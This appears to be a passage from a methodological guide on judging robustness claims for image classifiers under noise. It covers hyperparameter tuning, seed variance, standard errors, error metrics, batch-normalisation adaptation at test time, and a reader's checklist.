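3. Try the same number of settings for every method, say 20. The unregularised network gets 20 as well, since its learning rate also needs tuning. Decide in advance how to pick the winner, for example by the highest accuracy on the noisy validation images among settings that cost at most one point of clean accuracy. If the best setting is at the edge of the range, extend the range.
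4. Retrain each method's chosen setting from scratch with at least five new random seeds. The seed should control the starting weights, the order of the training images and their random alterations.
5. Test every network on clean images and on Gaussian, Poisson and salt-and-pepper noise at every level, using identical noisy images for all networks.
6. Plot accuracy against noise level for each noise, with the spread between seeds. Give the averages in a table beside clean accuracy, and mark any noise that a method used in training.

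Retraining with new seeds is necessary because the setting that scores best out of many has usually also had a lucky training run. Suppose all 20 settings are equally good, and accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3.75 points, as it did for the ResNet-18 of Patel and colleagues under Gaussian noise. The best of the 20 would then look about 7 points better than average, and the best of 60 almost 9 points better. An experimenter who tries more settings for a new method than for the baseline, and reports the results without retraining, can therefore report a gain that doesn't exist.

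Tuning itself adds random variation to the results. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, repeated three common tuning procedures 20 times each on several tasks, including CIFAR-10. On average, the choice of settings caused about as much variation as the random starting weights did. Ideally, an experimenter would repeat the tuning for every seed, but 100 repetitions took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for tuning once and retraining 100 times.

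The approach that needs less computation works fairly well if the retraining varies everything else, including which images are in the training set. Varying only the starting weights, which is common practice, is much less informative. Even on the most favourable task, the average of 100 such runs was no more precise than the average of two complete repetitions would be.

### Sampling error and variation between seeds

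A test set is a sample of all the images that a classifier might meet. If its accuracy on *n* independent images is *a*, the standard error from this sampling is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

At 62% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error of the accuracy is 0.49 points. Two networks tested on the same images share some of the sampling error, so only images that exactly one of them classifies correctly affect the comparison. If there are 2,000 such images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.45 points. A gain of two points would then be good evidence that one trained network beats another on this noise.

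A two-point lead from one run of each method would be very weak evidence that one training method beats another. With a standard deviation of 3.75 points across runs for each method, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 5.3 points. If the two methods are equally good, the new one will come out at least two points ahead about 35% of the time. Reporting the best of three runs instead of their average adds about three points by luck.

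Experimenters can easily miss this variation because it is small on clean images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small residual network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times and found a standard deviation of 0.15 points in accuracy. Most of that was luck with particular test images. When Jordan split the test set in two, the best quarter of the networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation would be 0.03 points across an unlimited supply of similar images.

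The standard deviation of 3.75 points under Gaussian noise is too large to be explained by luck with particular images. If each network made its errors independently from image to image, the standard deviation of accuracy on 10,000 images would be at most 0.5 points. Some of the networks therefore handle noise better than others. Jordan found a smaller effect of this kind when the test images differed from the training images. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the estimated standard deviation was 0.03 points on ordinary photographs and 0.26 on sketches.

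Clean accuracy doesn't show which runs are robust. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes 50 ResNet-50s that differed only in their seed. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on clean ImageNet photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones, and the two accuracies were at most weakly correlated. Longer training probably won't remove the variation. In a test with 500 seeds on clean CIFAR-10 images, *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) found that the spread between seeds stopped shrinking once accuracy levelled off.

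Using the same seed for both methods doesn't help much, because training is extremely sensitive to its starting point. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights can cause as much variation as changing the seed. The practical remedy is to run each method more times. With a standard deviation of 3.75 points, an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the 5% significance level requires about 4 runs per method for a gain of 10 points, 10 runs for 5 points and 56 runs for 2 points.

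Over three runs, Patel and colleagues' new design was 10.6 points more accurate than the ResNet-18 under Gaussian noise, with standard deviations of 1.07 and 3.75 points. A standard 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 2 to 19 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the numbers of runs given above are rough too.

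Bouthillier and colleagues suggest reporting the probability that a random run of the new method beats a random run of the old one, and treat 75% as a meaningful improvement. A true gain of two points here would give a probability of only 65%. In their simulations, comparing single runs falsely detected an improvement about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful ones. Their test, with 50 runs per method, lowered these rates to about 5% and 30%.

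### Five severities are not five samples

Treating the 50,000 images that CIFAR-10-C has for each noise as independent would put the sampling error at 62% accuracy at 0.22 points. But they show only 10,000 different photographs, and one that a network mislabels under mild noise will usually also fool it under strong noise. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of an average of *k* correlated results, each with variance *v*:

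$$v\left(\frac1k+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\right),$$

where ρ is the average correlation between two results. They use it for repeated training runs that share one set of tuned settings, but it applies equally to severities that share photographs. With *k* = 5, the standard error is 0.22 points if ρ = 0, 0.38 if ρ = 0.5 and 0.49 if ρ = 1. Nobody has to estimate ρ in practice. It is enough to average each photograph's five results first, and then calculate the standard error from the 10,000 averages.

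The same mistake is more serious with training runs. Three networks tested at five severities are three samples of the training method, not fifteen, because a network that happens to handle noise badly tends to do so at every severity. The standard deviation of 3.75 points is already for an average over the five severities, so averaging hasn't removed the variation.

In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested one network with and without an adjustment on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Their significance test treats the combinations as 75 independent pairs and gives a *p*-value below 10⁻¹². The average gain of 12 points is far too large to be sampling error, but the *p*-value doesn't measure how much the gain would vary between networks. Martnishn and Anderson's significance test has the same flaw, since it uses 57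 paired results from only three pairs of networks.

### Noisy error and the rise over clean error

Which regulariser performs best can depend on whether the score is the error on noisy images or the increase over the clean error. The table uses the CIFAR-100 results of Chun and colleagues, averaged over all corruptions.

| Training | Clean error | Corrupted error | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with cropping and mirroring | 16.45% | 45.11% | 28.66 points |
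| Ordinary, without them | 21.83% | 48.71% | 26.88 points |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 24.75% | 50.04% | 25.29 points |

The two scores rank the three networks in opposite orders. Judged by the rise in error, removing cropping and mirroring makes a network more robust, although it mislabels more images, both clean and corrupted. On the noise corruptions alone, adversarial logit pairing beats ordinary training on both scores, so the reversal comes from the other corruptions.

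The rise in error can also mislead on noise itself. When Wiemann and colleagues used noise in all training epochs instead of half, the rise on the noise group shrank from 18 points to 3, but only because the clean error increased.

Corrupted error is the right score for choosing a classifier, because it gives the share of corrupted images that the classifier will mislabel. The rise shows how much of that error the corruption caused, which helps to explain why a classifier fails. A user who expects both clean and noisy images needs a weighted average. If a share *q* of the images will be noisy, the expected error is

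$$(1-q)\,E_{\text{clean}}+q\,E_{\text{noisy}} .$$

Chun and colleagues' Gaussian noise training lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on clean images and raised it by 20.0 points on noisy ones. By this formula, it improves overall accuracy when more than about 13% of the images are noisy, assuming the noise is like that in the test.

### Unfair advantages and how to detect them

The largest unfair advantage is training on the test noise. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, tested a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10-C at severity 3. Its accuracy under Gaussian noise was 33.4% after ordinary training and 87.6% after training on the same noise at the same severity. This shows what is achievable when the noise is known in advance. To see how far the benefit extends, an experimenter can train one set of networks on each noise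 and test each set on all three. If accuracy is high only where the training and test noises match, the benefit is mostly specific to the training noise.

Differences in clean accuracy can also mislead, because a better optimiser or longer training may raise clean and noisy accuracy together without making the network less sensitive to noise. An experimenter can check for this by varying the strength of each regulariser and plotting noisy accuracy against clean accuracy. A method with higher noisy accuracy at the same clean accuracy offers a better trade-off. Testing each method at only one strength can't show this, because it may compare a weak version of one regulariser with a strong version of another.

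Tuning on the test corruptions, as Hoffman and colleagues partly did for their Jacobian penalty, is harder to spot because papers often mention it only in an appendix or not at all. The remedy is to choose the settings again using different corruptions and see whether the same settings perform best, as they did for Kireev and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Choosing when to stop training needs the same care. For every network, Patel and colleagues kept the version with the highest accuracy on the clean test images. Treating every network the same way limits the unfairness, but using validation images would have avoided the problem.

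### Batch-normalisation statistics from the test images

Some methods gain accuracy by adjusting the network during the test. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each channel's values and divides the result by a standard deviation. An ordinary test uses the means and standard deviations stored during training on clean images. Noise changes the channel's values, typically spreading them more widely, so the stored statistics no longer match them and later layers get inputs on an unfamiliar scale. Recomputing the statistics from a batch of noisy test images corrects much of this, without labels or any change to the weights.

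Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, measured the effect on ImageNet-C. Recomputing the statistics raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7% and lowered its AlexNet-normalised mCE from 76.7% to 62.2%. For small batches, they blend the stored and new means (and likewise the variances):

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{stored}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}},$$

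where *n* is the number of test images and *N* sets how much weight the stored value gets. With *N* = 16, even a single test image lowered the mCE to about 71%.

The gains are even larger for noise on CIFAR-10-C. Guha Majumdar and Saha applied the correction to a Wide ResNet-28-10 in batches of 200 images. Accuracy rose by 25.9 points on average over the three noises and by 12.2 points over all corruptions. At the strongest impulse noise, it rose from 27.1% to 63.7%. Benz and colleagues used only 32 images to correct their smaller network, and the gain varied greatly between noises at severity 3:

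| Noise | Stored statistics | Recomputed statistics | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 33.4% | 62.3% | 28.9 points |
| Shot | 46.3% | 63.7% | 17.4 points |
| Impulse | 59.2% | 66.4% | 7.2 points |

A gain of this size is larger than that of most regularisers, so comparing an adapted network with an unadapted one does not show which regulariser is better. Adaptation can also change which regulariser performs better. On ImageNet-C, the learned noise of Rusak and colleagues has a lower mCE than AugMix with stored statistics (63.4% against 65.3%), but a higher one with recomputed statistics (53.6% against 51.0%).

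The correction works so well on the benchmark partly because each batch contains a single corruption at a single severity. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions together, it reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Recomputing the statistics can also lower accuracy when the images are only slightly altered. It did so in 7 of the 75 conditions that Guha Majumdar and Saha tested, mostly under mild changes of brightness, fog or contrast.

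Small batches are another weakness of test-time adaptation. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, gives 200 images as a common batch size on the CIFAR test sets and calls reliance on batch size unrealistic. In *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), EATA, an adaptation method that relies on batch statistics, cut a wide residual network's error on CIFAR-10-C from 43.5% to 21.0% with batches of 16 images. With batches of two, the error was 45.5%, worse than with no adaptation.

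Adapting the normalisation statistics to the test images is legitimate for a camera whose noise stays constant for many pictures, but every method in the comparison should then do it. It can also happen by accident if a programmer forgets to switch the network from training mode to evaluation mode. With stored statistics, a prediction doesn't depend on the other images in the batch, so repeating the test with a batch size of one should give the same accuracy. A large drop means the network was using batch statistics.

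### Checklist for reading a robustness claim

- Find the noise formula and strengths, and check whether the experimenters added the noise before normalisation.
- Compare the baseline with other published networks of the same type. An undertrained baseline makes any new method look good.
- Check whether training included the test noise or a close relative of it.
- Look for the number of settings tried for each method and the images used to choose among them.
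- Count the training runs, and compare the gain with the spread between them. Ignore a gain of two points from single runs.
- If the paper gives a *p*-value, check whether its sample size counts trained networks or only images, severities and corruptions.
- Look up clean accuracy, and work out whether the headline score is an error, a rise or a ratio to another network's error.
- Check that every network used stored batch-normalisation statistics, or that every network recomputed them.
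- Look for separate results for each noise and level.
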